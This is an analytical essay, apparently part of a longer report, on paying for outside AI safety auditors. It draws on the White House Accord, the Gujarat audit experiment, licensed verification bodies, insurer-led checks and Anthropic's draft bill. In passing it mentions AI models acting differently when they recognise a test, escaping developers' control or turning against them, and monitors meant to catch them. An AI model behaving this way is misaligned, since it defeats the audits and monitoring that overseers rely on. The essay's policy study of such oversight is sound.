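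## Paying for outside auditors: the White House Accord and private verification bodies

Insurance, catastrophe bonds and safety subsidies all depend on an outsider finding out how carefully a developer works. In September 2026 six companies promised President Trump they would bring in outside auditors, and some legislators want to create a licensed industry of private inspectors. In most of these plans the developer chooses and pays its own inspector. A field experiment on pollution in India shows how badly this arrangement can fail and how to improve it.

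### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is two pages long, one of them signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. They committed their companies to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a committee of independent board members will receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

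All of this is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then, but the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

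The promises may still have some legal weight. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertised an independent audit and then blocked it could face a claim that it had misled the public.

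Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay the bill, since companies are to "hire" one, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

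The timetable could create a conflict of interest. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor with no standards to apply might help write them, and Desai warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the clause on auditors in full. The clause does not mention access to models, training records or staff. Each company can set the terms of access in its contract, much as OpenAI limited METR's investigators to seven questions. The clause also doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

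It also gives the auditor the narrow job of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended". Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on other work that it considered riskier. An auditor could have truthfully confirmed that the monitors were operating as intended just before an unmonitored test went wrong. The audits will be much more useful if the January standards specify which work a company must monitor.

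### Why a hired auditor may be lenient

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report carries a 60% chance that the developer will switch to another firm, the report costs the auditor an average of $3 million. Leniency costs nothing unless someone discovers it. Now suppose another evaluator repeats one audit in five, and an auditor caught being lenient loses $20 million in future business. Leniency then costs an average of $4 million, so the auditor loses less by reporting honestly.

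This arrangement hurts even honest auditors. A thorough audit takes longer and costs more, and a developer that only needs to show it has hired someone has little reason to pay the difference. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that the Accord needs rules partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut. This is the same adverse selection that drives careful sellers of AI products out of the market.

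### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on auditors' incentives. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

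The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed certification, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

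The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. They randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
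- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The change in terms therefore made auditors more honest, and the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

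The factories' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. That fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

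Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem with a more sophisticated product. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt, in which an internal surveillance team judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Investors could pay for their own ratings because they knew they would lose money if a borrower defaulted. Strangers whom an AI agent might harm don't know in advance that they are at risk, so someone else has to hire an auditor for them.

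### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If a thorough audit cost $10 million a year, the six signatories could fund all their audits for $60 million a year, about 0.015% of technology companies' projected yearly spending on AI infrastructure. Cost is therefore not a good reason to let developers pay their auditors directly.

Random assignment is harder with six companies and only a few qualified evaluators. A developer could reasonably object to an evaluator that also works for a rival, since the evaluator would see secrets worth billions of dollars. But the main benefit of assignment is that a company can't dismiss its auditor for a bad report. An outside body could preserve that benefit by choosing the auditor from a short list of acceptable evaluators and fixing the length of the contract.

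Back-checks are the hardest part, because they need a true reading to compare with. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney and expect a similar result. But no instrument measures whether an AI model is safe. Two honest evaluators can disagree, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

This weakens the deterrent. In the example above, an honest report is the better choice for the auditor if

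p × d × L > k × F

where p is the chance of a repeat audit, d the chance that the repeat audit exposes a lenient one, L the loss to an auditor who is caught, k the chance that a critical report loses the client and F the future profit from that client. The right side is $3 million. If d is 1, the left side is 0.2 × 1 × $20 million, or $4 million. If the repeat audit exposes only half of lenient reports, it falls to $2 million and leniency pays again. But if an outside body assigns the auditor, k is zero, and even this unreliable check is enough unless the auditor saves more than $2 million by doing less work. Independent assignment is therefore more important for AI than it was for factories, because the back-checks will be worse.

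A second auditor can check some facts about AI oversight in the logs, such as whether a monitor was running during a particular test or how long staff took to respond to an alert. An inspector's employer can also create a test with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a central body could arrange for a developer to switch off the monitors on ten harmless jobs a year. An auditor who found nine of the ten gaps would deserve more trust, and perhaps more pay, than one who found four.

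But tying pay to such checks could lead auditors to neglect whatever nobody can verify, such as whether a model would turn against its developer in an unusual situation. Paying a flat fee for that part of the work and having more than one evaluator give an opinion would probably do less damage than paying a bonus for accuracy.

Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator willing to punish factories that exceeded them, neither of which the Accord provides. An honest report that a developer's monitoring is poor will go to the developer's own board, which may fix the problem or decide that the risk is acceptable. Without a customer, insurer, court or regulator to act on the report, there is much less reason to expect an improvement in AI comparable to the fall in pollution.

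### Licensed verification bodies

The leading proposals for private inspection give the government a larger role than the Accord does. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, propose "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. For example, the government might require that fewer than one in a million agent jobs involve breaking into an outside system, and let the regulators decide whether that takes better monitors, isolated networks or both.

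Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Both points are persuasive, but the government still has to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. For common failures, it could count them. For a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a thousand years, a good regulator and a useless one would have the same record, so developers could choose whichever was cheaper.

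In 2025, Dean Ball proposed a framework for private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation and backed California's SB 813. The bill would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body, known as an independent verification organisation (IVO).

SB 813 failed in this year's session. According to Gabriel Weil's July essay in AI Frontiers, Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law creating a pilot scheme of up to five approved IVOs. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If Congress doesn't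 pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A liability shield gives developers a reason to accept inspection where the law doesn't require it, but it can weaken their incentive to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and would prevent $10 million of expected damages. A developer liable for those damages would buy it, but one with a complete shield would do so only if the IVO's standard required it. If a certificate only halved the damages the developer expected to pay, the safeguard would still save it $5 million, more than the safeguard's cost, so the developer would still buy it. Connecticut's partial protection is therefore the safer experiment, although how much it weakens the incentive will depend on how courts treat the certificates.

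### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a permanent outside team with access like an employee's. He named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

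Having evaluators work at the company every day would solve much of the access problem. Visitors who come for a few days see what the company has prepared, but evaluators who work there might notice that a dangerous test is about to start without monitors. They could raise the alarm before any harm was done, whereas lawsuits and investigations come afterwards.

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't replace those whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, as it withdrew its promise to pause. Access also doesn't include the right to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

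Long contact with clients can also bias auditors in subtler ways. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. An evaluator who works closely with a developer's safety team for two years will probably come to share its view of which risks are acceptable. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same auditors became much more truthful once their terms changed. Governments could rotate evaluators between companies, though developers would worry about their secrets leaking.

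### Whether insurers should hire the referees

Weil, whose liability proposals appeared earlier, thinks the IVO plans have a basic flaw. Developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so verifiers would compete by being lenient. He compares this to companies shopping for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Defenders of IVOs answer that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to question verifiers' technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such officials, it would have less need for private verifiers.

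The Gujarat experiment gives some support to each side. The old system already let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certification, and 29% of audits were still false, so the power to revoke licences is not enough by itself. But the regulator could check the auditors without being better than them at measuring pollution, by getting a second set of readings from a technical agency that had no reason to please the factory. A government could likewise pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of AI audits, at least for the parts with a clear answer.

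Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American company whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil notes that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. He argues that manufacturers can safely pay for testing today because a toaster's buyers are usually the people a defect would hurt, so they insist on a mark they can trust. But an AI agent can satisfy its buyer while harming someone else.

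Weil would instead make developers carry liability insurance and let insurers act as the verifiers. An insurer could employ specialists or hire an independent evaluator, whose client would lose money if the assessment were wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which takes much less knowledge of AI. Insurers would reassess a developer when it began a new frontier training run, publicly released a model's weights or built a model with abilities beyond those already tested.

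This gives the evaluator's client a much better reason to want an accurate evaluation. In the earlier example of a mutual insurer, a developer with a 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $20 billion accident paid a fair premium of $95 million. If a lenient evaluator convinced the insurer that the chance was 1 in 400, the insurer would charge half as much and lose an average of $47.5 million a year. The insurer should therefore be willing to pay well for accuracy.

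However, the insurer that believed the lenient evaluator may not lose money on its mistake for many years. If the annual risk is 1 in 200, there is a 95% chance that the developer will have no such accident in ten years. Until one happens, the insurer will look more efficient and win customers with its lower price. Weil writes that insurers would price reasonably likely harms correctly because they pay for their errors. This is convincing for accidents that happen every few years, but much less so for one this rare.

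Weil concedes that for the most extreme disasters an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the insurer could never cover the loss. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect, so the government would still need some of its own experts.

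The two approaches are compatible. Weil says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect its licensed verifiers to compulsory insurance. Companies that build AI agents can already buy something similar. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the insurance start-up AIUC. It combines a standard audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Frequent testing is valuable because agents improve so quickly that an annual audit would soon be out of date.

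### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's auditing terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

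The payment rule prevents the crudest form of bribery but leaves the main incentive for leniency in place. The auditor in the earlier example was lenient even though its fee didn't depend on the result, because a critical report might end a contract worth $5 million in future profit. To remove that incentive, the draft would need to have an outside body choose the evaluator, or at least forbid dismissing one after a bad report. Registration also sounds like a weaker requirement than the licence in the FRONTIER Act.

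The reporting rule has gaps too. The 72 hours begin when the assessment ends, so an evaluator that found a serious problem in its first week could take another month to finish before it had to tell the government. An evaluator might also find that a developer runs dangerous tests without monitors, which would be the most useful warning an auditor could give but may not count as an imminent danger.

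The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Anthropic's draft bill angered many safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. If so, better audits would achieve little, because the government would learn more about dangerous models but have less power to stop them. Anthropic responded that it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

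Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft turned policies the company had advocated for months into legislative language, but did not include everything the company wants in law. Some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to write them into policy. These seem to include embedded evaluators, which Amodei had asked governments to require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, so a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiation. He has a point, particularly about the auditing terms, because Anthropic had already promised to give outsiders much more access than the draft seems to demand of its competitors. It would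 have given up relatively little by asking Congress for the stronger version.
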